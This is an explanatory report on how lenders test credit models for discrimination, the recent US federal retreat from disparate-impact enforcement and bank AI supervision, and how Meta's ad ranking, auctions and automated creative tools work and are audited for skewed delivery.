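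The guidance is also optional. The regulators state that it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They may still act if poor management of model risk results in violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices. If a bank skipped validation and its model then endangered the bank, examiners could object to the danger but not to the bank's failure to follow SR 26-2.

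The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. A bank's general risk management is supposed to cover them. In April the OCC said the three regulators planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. An opinion article in the trade publication American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that bankers would have to work out many concerns about these systems themselves.

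Regulators defend this flexibility by arguing that a practice that suits one bank may be useless at another. This argument is reasonable for accuracy, since a bank has a motive to look for mistakes that lose it money, but it is less convincing for errors that harm applicants instead.

### How a lender looks for discrimination

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) forbids discrimination in all credit, and the Fair Housing Act (1968) forbids it in mortgages and other housing matters. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, such as scoring an applicant lower because of her race, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Models seldom include race as a variable, so most arguments about them concern disparate impact.

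Lenders have tested for both kinds of discrimination for decades but have published little about how they do it. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers from dozens of organisations. Every interviewee at an institution covered by the fair-lending laws described a team responsible for compliance. Lenders typically start by ranking their models by how directly they affect customers. Models that approve loans or set interest rates get the most thorough tests.

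Reviewers first examine the model's variables. They remove protected characteristics, ask whether each remaining variable has an intuitive connection to repaying a loan, and check whether any correlates so closely with race or sex that it serves as a substitute. Some institutions keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, where red means banned and yellow means somebody must investigate. This review can miss variables that look harmless individually but together reveal an applicant's race.

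The next test compares results between groups, and for that the lender needs to know who belongs to which group. Mortgage applicants can disclose their race, but lenders generally do not collect it for other loans. They estimate it from surname and address instead, with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose half the people with the applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and that the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying the surname share by the neighbourhood rate gives 0.5 × 4 = 2 for Black and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 2 / 2.5, or 80%. The method assumes that, within each group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live.

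Many lenders began using estimates of borrowers' race to test for discrimination after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, indicated in a white paper that they could. Black and colleagues found that because regulators accept these estimates, lenders have a reason to avoid asking borrowers for their actual race.

Once the lender has estimated applicants' groups, it can calculate the adverse impact ratio, which is the approval rate of the protected group divided by that of the comparison group. If a model approves 45% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Lenders also check whether the gap could be due to chance. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a gap of 15 percentage points is nearly seven times its standard error. With 40 in each group, the same gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error,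 so the lender could not rule out chance.

Errors in the estimated groups can hide a gap. Suppose 20% of the people in each estimated group really belong to the other, and that their approval rates match those of their true group. The measured approval rates become

0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 60% = 48%

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% = 57%

and the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84. A lender that investigates only below 0.80, a benchmark that US employment regulators made popular, would stop there. If the people whom the method misplaces differ from the rest of their group, the error could also exaggerate the gap.

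Lenders disagree about what to measure. Some use the average difference in scores instead of approval rates. A lawyer at one institution told Black and colleagues that it compares the model's predicted default rates for each group with their past default rates, and treats the model as low risk if it does not make the historical gap worse. This test shows whether the predictions match past default rates, but not whether the lender could have made equally good decisions with a smaller gap.

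Tests also concentrate on race and sex. An engineer said that firms had little interest in testing for other protected characteristics because regulators were content with what the firms already did. Lenders have hardly any data on some of these characteristics, such as disability.

### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

A low ratio does not prove that a model is illegal. A lender can justify a disparity by showing that the model meets a legitimate business need. Much of the dispute is then about whether another model would meet that need with a smaller disparity. Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative.

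Suppose the lender in the example finds one:

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, comparison group | 60% | 60% |
| Approval rate, protected group | 45% | 52% |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| AUC | 0.780 | 0.775 |

The alternative model approves 70 more of every 1,000 applicants in the protected group than the current model does, without approving fewer people in the comparison group overall. It is slightly less accurate. The current model's AUC of 0.780 means that it correctly ranks 780 of every 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one person who repays, while the alternative correctly ranks 775.

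A lender can't tell from the AUC whether five pairs in 1,000 are worth any money, because the AUC averages over every possible cut-off and the lender uses only one. Suppose the lender from the previous section, which earns 800 on a repaid loan and loses 6,000 on a default, has 1,000 applicants from the protected group and 4,000 from the comparison group. The current model approves 2,850 of them. If 5% of those borrowers default, the lender earns 1,311,000. The alternative approves 2,920 and earns more than that as long as its default rate stays below about 5.16%. At 5.1% the lender gains about 12,000 by switching, and at 5.3% it loses about 27,000, so a lender that rejects the alternative because of its AUC might miss out on extra profit.

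The teams interviewed measure performance in different ways, including AUC, simple accuracy, forecast losses in dollars and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of borrowers who default and those who repay. They also differ in how much performance they will give up. Some firms accept a fall of 1–2%, which would admit the alternative in the table, since its AUC is only 0.6% lower. Others accept no fall. One outside supplier described modellers who argued that a change of one millionth in the AUC was meaningful.

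Another supplier pointed out that a bank may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% through drift before retraining it, yet refuse a much smaller decline that would narrow a gap between groups. If a 2.5% decline from drift is too small to threaten the bank, so is a 2.5% decline from switching to a fairer model, even though drift is an accident and switching is a choice.

### Why the usual search finds so little

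Most participants described "drop-one" analysis as their main remedy. The lender removes one variable, retrains the model, checks the gap and the accuracy, then puts the variable back and tries the next. This can work for a small model in which one variable causes most of the gap. In a large model, other variables carry much of the same information, so removing the postcode changes little if the model still has the distance to the nearest branch and the shops where the applicant spends money.

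Drop-one also tests very few of the possible models. A model with 200 variables has 200 versions with one variable missing, 19,900 with two missing and more than 1.3 million with three missing, and changing the settings that control how the model learns creates even more. A few firms build thousands of candidate models and pick the one with the smallest gap within their accuracy tolerance. An engineer at a firm that trained one neural network against another found this method much more effective than drop-one.

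Many lenders fear that developers who use data on race to reduce a disparate impact are committing disparate treatment. Black and colleagues disagree with this view, but because of it, developers often have no access to demographic data or even to the results of the fairness tests. One engineer described developers who were told only that their model had to change, and had to guess how. One bank gives its developers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can run it, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out the underlying demographic information.

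Having many protected groups also makes the search harder, because an alternative that narrows the gap for one group can widen it for another. One participant described a grid of two by seven demographic categories.

### Who decides whether to switch?

Business executives decide whether to adopt a less discriminatory model, with advice from the fair-lending team. They usually also decide how much lost accuracy would make an alternative unacceptable, and an outside supplier called the argument over that standard "the source of half of my misery in life". Several participants said that an executive may reject a less discriminatory alternative as too expensive and accept the legal risk of keeping the original model.

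If a bank keeps a model with a disparate impact, it often prepares a memo for its regulator. The memo lists the variables, the test results and any alternatives the bank rejected, with its reasons. Black and colleagues found that firms preparing such paperwork could end up looking more for a defensible explanation than for a better model. A lawyer at one institution said it often did not test models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify the results.

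Firms tested their models for discrimination mainly because US financial regulators can send examiners to inspect a lender's fair-lending work without waiting for a complaint. Participants worried far more about these examinations than about private lawsuits, and several said the testing would not happen without the examinations. An applicant who suspects discrimination by a model has little evidence, while an examiner can ask for the model's approval rates.

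The study's sample was not representative and left out small institutions and state regulators. People who work in compliance may describe it too favorably, which makes the unflattering findings more believable. The study describes the years before federal policy changed.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In a 2025 memo, the CFPB said it would no longer pursue bias cases based solely on statistical evidence. A presidential executive order then suggested that disparate impact liability violates the Constitution. In July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop examining banks for disparate impact. Moore & Van Allen's *OCC Bulletins And Proposed Rules Provide Relief For Community Banks* (2025) reports that from January 2026 the OCC no longer required a fair-lending risk assessment in every examination cycle at banks with up to $30 billion in assets. The OCC also proposed to abolish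 a data system, dating from 1979, for monitoring national banks' compliance with the fair-lending laws, calling the system obsolete and largely duplicative.

The CFPB then removed disparate impact from Regulation B, the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act against many lenders that are not banks, also moved away from disparate impact in a statement on 7 August 2026.

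The legal case for the CFPB's change rests on the wording of the Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics but lacks the language about adverse effects that the Supreme Court relied on when it recognised disparate impact in other laws. Supporters also argue that a statistical gap can have innocent causes, such as differences in income or debt, and that the threat of liability pushes lenders to manage their results by race, which is itself discriminatory.

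Opponents reply that courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact, and Black and colleagues note that an agency's rule does not settle what the Act itself prohibits. Opponents can add that, under the doctrine, a lender with unequal approval rates can keep its model if it has a good reason for the gap. Automated models also have no intentions, and their developers may never have thought about race. If the law covers only deliberate discrimination, a harmful model that nobody designed to discriminate would usually be lawful, even when the lender had a better one available.

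Critics and defenders of disparate impact disagree most over the choice between the models in the table. Neither model uses race, and each applies one formula to every applicant, but the lender would choose the alternative because of its effect on a racial group. Critics consider that a racial decision, while defenders say the lender is avoiding needless harm. The critics' objection is weakest where the alternative is just as profitable, because the lender then has little business reason to prefer the original.

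Mortgage lenders can still be held liable for disparate impact after the federal change, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it. Applicants can also still sue under either Act. But the interviews suggest that examinations mattered more to lenders than lawsuits did, and the federal agencies have cut back examinations.

### What the states can do instead

Some state attorneys general have continued to bring or prepare such cases under their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. Her office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by scoring applicants partly on the average default rate at their college. No court ruled on the allegations, but Earnest agreed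 to testing and internal controls. Deciding whether to use a variable like this takes judgment, because it may well help to predict default, but using it penalizes applicants for what other students did. In December 2025 the civil rights division of the New Jersey attorney general's office adopted detailed rules on disparate impact under state law.

States have less power over the largest banks. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed states to sue national banks under state fair-lending laws but not to examine them as a supervisor would. The interviewed compliance staff worried more about examinations than about lawsuits. State regulators do examine state-chartered banks and many other lenders, and in September 2026 their national association published a framework for assessing AI at the firms they supervise.

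### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

In *Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC announced guidance, issued on 4 November 2026, to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. Under an executive order, the federal government now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, and the term does not indicate how capable the systems are.

The OCC's framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), which quotes from the text, describes four illustrative risk tiers. The tier depends on factors such as how serious a decision is, whether the bank can reverse it and how much the system does without a person. Real-time credit decisions are in the top tier, and AI-assisted underwriting is in the tier below. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory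 Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC attaches no fixed controls to any tier.

The OCC's AI examiner framework creates no new duties. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), an examiner cannot issue a "matter requiring attention", the formal notice that a bank must fix a problem, solely because the bank departs from the framework.

Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the framework later that month. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group mainly objects that the OCC ignores the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and that it lets banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending.

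The group's criticism is too strong on reasons, because one factor in the OCC's tiers is whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal purposes such as adverse action notices, the statements of reasons that lenders must give after a refusal. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the framework also leaves banks' fair-lending duties unchanged. But including traceability in a risk score does not require anyone to look for wrongly refused applicants or for a less discriminatory model. An AI system could give every refused applicant a traceable reason and still refuse one demographic group far more often than necessary. The group's criticism on fair lending holds up because the framework relies on existing law just as federal agencies have stopped enforcing much of it.

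The framework would also do little for most people denied loans by lending models today, because older predictive models, such as the boosted trees that score loan applications, stay under SR 26-2, which focuses on financial consequences.

Phillip Basil of Better Markets also objects that the framework omits a basic principle of bank supervision, that directors and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, the framework's 16 components do include governance and accountability, and examiners are to identify who monitors a system and who answers for it. But a bank could satisfy that by naming a middle manager, so Basil's narrower point about the board may still stand.

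His other objection, that the OCC is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk, is harder to support. The OCC explicitly tells examiners to assess AI under existing categories, such as credit and compliance risk, rather than as its own category. The OCC does give AI its own tiers, but a bank can rank its AI systems by danger and still count a bad lending decision as credit risk.

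Better Markets wants lenders to explain every adverse credit decision they make with AI and to submit their models to independent audits. An explanation would help an applicant whose file contains a mistake. An auditor would need the decisions on thousands of applicants to find a gap like the one between 45% and 60%, and no single applicant can see those decisions.

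## How does a platform choose which advertisement each person sees?

An advertising platform has one space to fill and millions of advertisements that could fill it, so it ranks them against one another, whereas a lender's model compares each applicant with a fixed cut-off. Each appearance of an advertisement on someone's screen is called an impression. Ad delivery is the platform's choice of who sees an advertisement within the audience the advertiser allowed.

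### From tens of millions of advertisements to one

Suppose Maya is scrolling through Instagram and reaches a space for an advertisement. An advertisement is eligible if Meta has approved it, the advertiser has money left to spend and Maya belongs to the permitted audience. Meta has tens of millions of advertisements it could show, according to AdExchanger.

Meta's retrieval system, Andromeda, first cuts the advertisements to a shortlist. MediaPost's *Meta Discloses 'Andromeda' Ad Retrieval* quotes the company as saying that a few thousand remain. If the system started with 30 million and kept 3,000, one in 10,000 would make the shortlist. The rest cannot win, however much their advertisers would have paid. In October 2026 Meta described a second retrieval model, similar to a small language model, that predicts which advertisements are relevant from the posts and advertisements Maya has engaged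 with. Meta adds this model's suggestions to the original shortlist.

Larger models then rank the shortlist by estimating how likely Maya is to do what each advertiser wants, such as click or buy. Meta does much of this work before she opens the app. Meta's *From user sequences to scaling laws* (2026) describes how one model processes thousands of her past views, clicks and purchases and stores a numerical summary. When she reaches the advertising space, a faster model combines that summary with her latest activity and the details of each advertisement. The summary doesn't depend on any particular advertisement, so Meta can reuse it for all of them.

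Another model, which Meta launched on Instagram in late 2025, also processes Maya's data once per request instead of once per advertisement. Meta says this helps the model respond in roughly 100 milliseconds, even though it is comparable in size to a large language model.

After an auction picks the winning advertisement, Maya sees it, and Meta records whether she clicks or hides it. If she buys something on the advertiser's website, the shop can send Meta a record of the purchase. Meta's models learn from these results, but only for the advertisement she saw. Nobody finds out whether she would have bought something from one of the losing advertisers. Lenders have the same gap in their records of refused applicants.

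### The auction

The advertiser with the highest bid does not always win. Dotidot's *Meta Ads auction*, a guide from an advertising software company, gives the rule as roughly

total value = bid × predicted action rate + ad quality

and the advertisement with the highest total value wins. The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the result it wants, and the predicted action rate is the probability that this person will produce that result. According to Marin Software's *How to structure for scale on Facebook*, the quality term draws on feedback from people who view or hide the advertisement, and on signs of low quality in the advertisement itself.

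Suppose advertiser A bids $20 for a purchase, advertiser B bids $8, and both have a quality term of zero. Both advertisers allow their ads to be shown to Maya and another user, Tom.

| Person | Predicted rate for A | Total value of A | Predicted rate for B | Total value of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 1% | $0.20 | 3% | $0.24 | B |
| Tom | 1.5% | $0.30 | 2% | $0.16 | A |

Maya and Tom see different advertisements although neither advertiser distinguished between them. A purchase is worth 20/8, or 2.5, times as much to A's advertiser as to B's, so B wins only when its predicted rate is more than 2.5 times A's. B's rate is three times A's for Maya, so she sees B. For Tom it is only 1.33 times A's, so he sees A even though he is more likely to buy from B. If the predicted rates differ between men and women, or between racial groups, the same calculation can give them different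 advertisements without anyone asking for it.

Small errors in the estimated rate can change which ad wins. If B's true rate for Maya were 2.4%, its total value would be $0.192 and A should have won. Maya could not notice this, and B's advertiser would see only that sales were slightly below expectations.

The probabilities need to be calibrated as well as correctly ordered. If Meta's model doubled every predicted rate, the winners in the table would stay the same, because both totals would double. But if A had a quality term of $0.05, the same error would change the result. With accurate rates, A would win Maya's impression by $0.25 to $0.24. With doubled rates, B would win by $0.48 to $0.45, because the quality term would not double with the predictions.

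In many campaigns the advertiser doesn't set each bid either. According to Meta's *Optimized Cost Per Mille Ads*, advertisers can state how much an outcome is worth to them, and Meta's software then bids for them within their budget. In Tom's case, A wins with any bid above $10.67. If the software lowered A's bid to $10 to make the budget last, Tom would see B instead, even though neither his behaviour nor the advertiser's instructions had changed.

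### Real-time bidding on the open web

Meta makes the predictions, runs the auction and owns the apps where most of the advertisements appear. On news sites, blogs and many independent apps, separate firms share this work through real-time bidding. When a page starts to load, the publisher's software offers the space to an exchange, which sends a description of the impression to many bidding firms. Each firm predicts how the visitor will respond, chooses an advertisement from one of its clients and submits a bid, usually within a fraction of a second. The exchange generally sells the space to the highest bidder.

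| Firm | Data it typically has | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The visitor's activity on its own site or app | Which spaces to sell, the minimum price and which advertisers to block |
| Exchange | The page or app, size of the space, device, approximate location, often an identifier for the visitor, and the bids | Which bid wins |
| Bidding firm | The exchange's description, plus its own or purchased records about that identifier | Whether to bid, how much and with which advertisement |
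| Advertiser | Sales on its own site and reports from the bidding firm | The budget, the goal and any sites to avoid |

The identifier usually comes from a cookie in the browser or a code on the phone. If the visitor has blocked it, a bidding firm may know little beyond the page, the device and the rough location. Two firms can therefore predict very different responses from the same person. Firms that lose the bidding also receive the description, so one page view can spread information about a visitor to many companies.

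Separate predictions also lead to what economists call the winner's curse, where the firm that most overestimates an impression's value tends to win it. A single platform largely avoids this problem. Suppose A and B use different bidding firms, and each firm bids what it thinks the impression is worth. With the rates from the table, B's firm bids $0.24 to show Maya an ad. If A's firm estimates her response rate at 1.3% instead of the correct 1%, it bids $0.26 and wins an impression worth only $0.20 to A. Bidding firms try to protect themselves by bidding below their estimates.

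Meta could in principle reconstruct why Maya saw B on its own platform, because it holds the bids, the predictions and the results. On the open web, an investigator would need records from the exchange and every firm that bid. Some firms may also have declined to bid for reasons recorded only in their own systems.

### Choices that advertisers have handed over

Advertisers used to describe the people they wanted to reach, and the platform found them. Buyers split an audience into groups, compared the results and moved money to the group that responded best. Meta's ranking models now do this automatically, and Meta's Matt Steiner told AdExchanger that targeting is becoming less important as the models improve. According to Marketing Brew's *How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation* (2026), agencies now upload many different advertisements, show them to a broad audience and let Meta work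 out which ones suit which people. One agency calculated that a single client request would require 1,000 images, videos and other items.

Default settings also encourage advertisers to use automated audience selection. In July 2026 Meta extended its automated audience setting to new campaigns for housing, jobs and financial products created through its developer tools. The setting turns on automatically if the advertiser has left the audience at its default or relaxed options (Farah and Jain, 2026, *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0*). An advertiser that has set tighter limits must specify whether the setting is on or off.

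Advertisers have also lost some control over placements, the positions where an advertisement can appear, such as the Instagram feed, Facebook search results or other companies' apps. In October 2025 Meta introduced an option that lets it spend up to 5% of a sales or leads campaign's budget on each placement the advertiser has excluded. An advertiser that excluded four placements could have up to 20% of its budget spent on them. PPC Land's *Some Meta advertisers lose placement controls with bid cuts capped at 90* (2026) describes the option as on by default. Developers had to switch it on, according to Meta's *Introducing limited spend on excluded placements in Marketing API* (2025), so the default may have depended on how the advertiser bought its advertisements.

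In August 2026 the trade publication Social Media Today reported that Meta was telling some advertisers it would soon remove the placements option and the option to exclude whole platforms. The notices gave no date. Days later Bram Van der Hallen, a digital marketing specialist, wrote that some advertisers were already losing the control, though he had not seen this himself. PPC Land found no public announcement of a general removal, and Meta's help pages still described manual placement that week.

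Advertisers who lose the control can still use value rules, which raise or lower their bids for particular placements, but Meta caps the reduction at 90%. In Tom's case, a 90% cut would reduce A's bid from $20 to $2 and its total value from $0.30 to $0.03, and A would still win wherever its rivals' total values were below $0.03. Value rules are therefore enough for an advertiser that finds a placement too expensive, but not for one that must stay out of it for legal reasons. Advertisers can also block particular publishers and filter out sensitive content, but these controls apply to a whole account, so an agency that runs several clients from one account can't use them for only one client.

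### Images and discounts nobody approved

Meta's software can also change the advertisement itself. In *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers* (Parisi, 2026), Brie Read, chief executive of the British clothing brand Snag, said Meta had altered Snag's advertisements even though the company had opted out of every AI feature it could find. She said the altered versions made some models thinner and replaced Black models with white women, and one showed a woman with three legs. An executive at the agency Iced Media had not seen other advertisements go out without consent, but she confirmed that Meta and TikTok turn on many AI features automatically.

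Marketing Brew's *Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026) reports similar trouble from other advertisers. In one advertisement for a patio company, the software stretched the picture until grass seemed to grow over the patio. Another agency complained that features it had disabled came back on when it copied an approved advertisement. Meta said that since March 2026, when an advertiser opts out of its automatic creative changes, it has applied that choice to future campaigns. The agency's complaint dates from early 2026, so it may predate that fix.

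A wrong discount can cost a seller money directly. Meta's software can detect offers on a shop's website and display them in the shop's advertisements. In an earlier version of the feature, Meta told advertisers it would show discounts "when we think they are likely to increase performance", according to Jon Loomer's *Offers Added to Ad Sources*. Van der Hallen found that Meta could add these offers to a copied advertisement even if the shop had turned promotions off on the original, Hutchinson reported in November 2026 in *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts*.

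The discounts were real offers from the shops' own websites, but a shop may have meant an offer only for customers already browsing its site. Suppose it pays $70 for a product and sells it for $100, or for $80 with the discount. The discount cuts its profit per sale from $30 to $10, so it needs three times as many sales to earn the same amount. A system designed to increase purchases would record even a 50% increase as a success, although the shop's profit would have halved. If customers would have found the discount anyway, the advertisement costs the shop much less.

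A permission in Commerce Manager, a separate Meta tool for managing products, allows the software to use detected offers in other campaigns, and advertisers can turn it off. Meta's spokesperson Simone Levien gave a similar answer when Marketing Brew asked about AI-altered images in April, months before the discount reports. She said that advertisers could opt out of AI creative testing at any time, that the tests used a small share of impressions, and that advertisers were "always in control". The discount case weakens that last claim, because a seller that turns promotions off on an advertisement would not expect a setting in another tool to override that choice on a copy.

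Google has a similar feature. *Google Ads now reads offers off your landing pages* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that Google attaches offers such as "buy one get one free" to some advertisers' campaigns and checks them again within 24 hours. Advertisers can opt out.

Meta planned to make advertisers "solely responsible" for what its AI features create or change, including features that Meta switches on itself, according to *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026). Earlier wording placed responsibility on advertisers who chose to use the tools. Meta paused the new terms indefinitely on 5 November 2026, after news publishers objected to another part of the package, Rijo reported in *Meta halts its Nov 20 terms that would let it crawl business websites*. The existing terms remain in force.

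### Does automation work better for advertisers?

Meta's case for automation is that it produces more results for the same money. The company has published a series of gains:

| Change | Gain that Meta claims |
|---|---|
| Faster large ranking model on Instagram, from late 2025 | 3% more conversions and 5% higher click-through rate among the users it covered |
| New models of user histories, with other improvements | 6% more conversions on Instagram and 3% on Facebook |
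| Ranking improvements on Facebook, second quarter of 2026 | 15.7% more conversions and 8.3% more clicks |
| Automatic instead of manual placements | 11.7% lower cost per action |

A conversion is a result the advertiser wants, such as a purchase. The gains cover different periods and overlapping systems, so they can't be added together. For the placement result, PPC Land notes that Meta gives no sample size or dates and does not explain how advertisers in the manual group chose their placements. An advertiser that picked two placements and one that picked six would both count as manual, although their costs could differ greatly.

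A lower cost per purchase also doesn't prove that the advertisements caused more purchases. Some people who see an advertisement would have bought the product anyway, and a model that looks for likely buyers may be especially good at finding them. Suppose an advertiser spends $10,000 on each of two campaigns:

| | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases after seeing the advertisement | 500 | 566 |
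| Purchases that would have happened anyway | 100 | 200 |
| Purchases the advertisement caused | 400 | 366 |
| Cost per purchase counted | $20.00 | $17.67 |
| Cost per purchase caused | $25.00 | $27.32 |

The automated campaign looks about 11.7% cheaper, the same as Meta's figure, but each additional sale costs 9% more. With different invented numbers, automation could just as easily be better on both measures. To find out how many additional sales an advertisement produces, an advertiser has to withhold it from a random group of people and compare their purchases with everybody else's.

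Outside accounts of Meta's tools are mixed. Curtis Howland, a marketing executive who turns them off for his clients, told Marketing Brew that Meta's AI-made advertisements were "really bad". He was judging the images, so the ranking system could still be good at deciding who sees an advertisement that a person made. Meta's advertising revenue rose 27% in a year to $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which suggests that many advertisers find its service worth buying. But they buy the whole service, including parts they would rather switch off, so it is unclear from revenue alone whether each automated feature helps them.

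A small seller would struggle to test this for itself. Suppose it shows an advertisement to 50,000 people and withholds it from another 50,000, and the two groups make 500 and 450 purchases. The difference of 50 is about 1.6 times its standard error of 31, so it could easily be due to chance. With ten times as many people in each group and the same purchase rates, the difference would be more than five times its standard error. Meta can routinely run tests of that size, but most businesses that rely on its results cannot.

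## Who detects discrimination and fraud in automated advertising?

People who buy worthless shares after watching a fake celebrity endorsement can report the fraud once they discover it, usually after losing their money. Discrimination in ad delivery stays hidden unless someone looks for it, because people who were never shown a job advertisement don't know they missed it. Investigators look for skew, where one group sees an advertisement much more often than another even though the advertiser allowed both groups to see it.

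### Buying two advertisements to test a platform

Outside researchers look for skew in who sees advertisements by running paired-advertisement experiments. They buy two advertisements with the same permitted audience, budget and timing, and vary one feature, such as the picture or the employer. Other factors may affect who sees the advertisements, such as more women than men using the app that day or rival advertisers bidding more to reach women, but these apply to both. If one advertisement then reaches far more women than the other, the likely causes are chance, which the researchers can calculate, and the platform software's response to the feature they changed.

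Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, introduced the method on Facebook by running housing advertisements with identical targeting and budgets. Some reached an audience that was over 72% Black, and others reached one that was about 51% Black. They found skew in job advertisements too. The skew could appear at the start of a run, before many people had clicked or scrolled past, so the researchers concluded that Facebook's software was probably classifying each advertisement's image and predicting whom it would interest. These results describe only Facebook in 2019 and the advertisements the researchers bought.

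Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who saw an advertisement. Auditors infer it using public voter records, which in North Carolina include race. They might upload a list of Black voters from one half of the state and white voters from the other, then use Meta's location report to work out the race of the people who saw the advertisement. Repeating the test with the halves swapped shows whether geography caused any difference in how often each group saw it.

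Without such records, auditors have to guess viewers' demographics. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana and Korolova, 2024) showed that wrong guesses can make a paired test miss real skew. As in the lending example, misclassifying one person in five narrows the measured gap. If one advertisement's audience is 55% Black and the other's is 45% Black, the measured gap is six points instead of ten. With 500 viewers for each advertisement, the true gap is 3.2 times its standard error, but the measured gap is only 1.9 times, too small for the 99% confidence that auditors often require. Imana and Korolova propose adjusting the test for the expected error rate.

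Auditors also need to control settings that many advertisers now leave to the platform. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) criticises earlier experiments for using automatic placement, because Meta's software could show one version of an ad mostly on Instagram and the other mostly on Facebook, and the two platforms have different users.

### When is a skewed audience discrimination?

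In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana and colleagues (2021) found that Facebook showed job advertisements to audiences that differed by sex in ways qualifications could not explain. They advertised similar jobs at pairs of companies, one of which employed a larger share of women than the other. The same people would qualify for both jobs, so a platform could not defend a difference between the two audiences by arguing that more men than women are qualified. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, although their test could have missed a small one.

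Skew can also arise from prices, even when the software makes no prediction about who wants the job. Suppose it costs $5 to show an advertisement to 1,000 men and $8 to show it to 1,000 women, because other advertisers compete harder for women. An employer that spends $50 on each group buys 10,000 impressions among men and 6,250 among women, so 62% go to men. Software that bought only the cheapest impressions would skew the audience further. Lambrecht and Tucker found this pattern in advertisements for science and technology jobs, which reached more men because showing them to women cost more.

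*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) studied a US state agency that used Google Search to advertise a website for people starting businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally because women own fewer of the state's businesses. Over 31 weeks in 2024, 55% of the ads in the campaign set to maximise clicks went to men, counting only users whose gender Google had inferred. Men clicked more often, so favouring them would increase clicks, but the researchers could not isolate the cause of the imbalance from outside Google.

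Their comparison is weaker than a paired experiment because they compared the audience with the state's population rather than with the people who searched for those business terms. If men made 55% of the searches, a system that ignored gender would have produced the same result. The agency still had a practical problem, since fewer women than men saw its offer of help.

It tried to correct this for six weeks in 2025 by splitting its budget equally between campaigns aimed at men and campaigns aimed at women. In half of the new campaigns it also included users whose gender Google did not know, because targeting only men and women leaves out these users, who may be more likely to be poor or non-binary. The table shows men's share of the impressions.

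| Google's instruction | Original campaign | Men and women targeted separately | Separately, with unknown users included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise clicks | 55.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Maximise conversions | 48.6% | 52.6% | 49.4% |

Including unknown users barely changed the clicks campaign. Its 99% confidence interval ran from 53.3% to 56.1%, so the agency could not rule out that there was no improvement. Excluding them had more effect, but it cost more per impression and pushed the conversions campaign too far towards men. American landlords and employers could not use this method because platforms bar advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by demographic group.

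### What the platform's data would add

A paired test can show that a platform treated two advertisements differently, but it can seldom show which part of the system caused the difference. On Meta, the advertiser does not see the bid for each user, the predicted action rate or the quality score, and any of these could have caused it. An investigator with those records could rerun the auctions with one of the three values held constant and see whether the difference disappeared.

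Outsiders also cannot say how common skew is, because they test only a handful of advertisements that they wrote themselves, often on subjects where they expected a difference. Observational studies cover more real advertisements but are weaker at identifying the cause of skew. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) reports that parties' advertisements were delivered differently to men and women, but states that its data cannot support a claim about the cause.

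Even the platform would struggle to measure the harm, because its logs record who saw a job advertisement but not who else would have applied and been hired if they had seen it.

### The 2022 settlement with Meta

ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in 2016 that Facebook's advertising tools could allow discrimination. The US housing department filed a complaint in 2018, and in June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and filed a settlement on the same day. The lawsuit was the federal government's first case against algorithmic bias under the Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Meta denied wrongdoing, paid the maximum legal penalty of $115,054, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System for housing advertisements.

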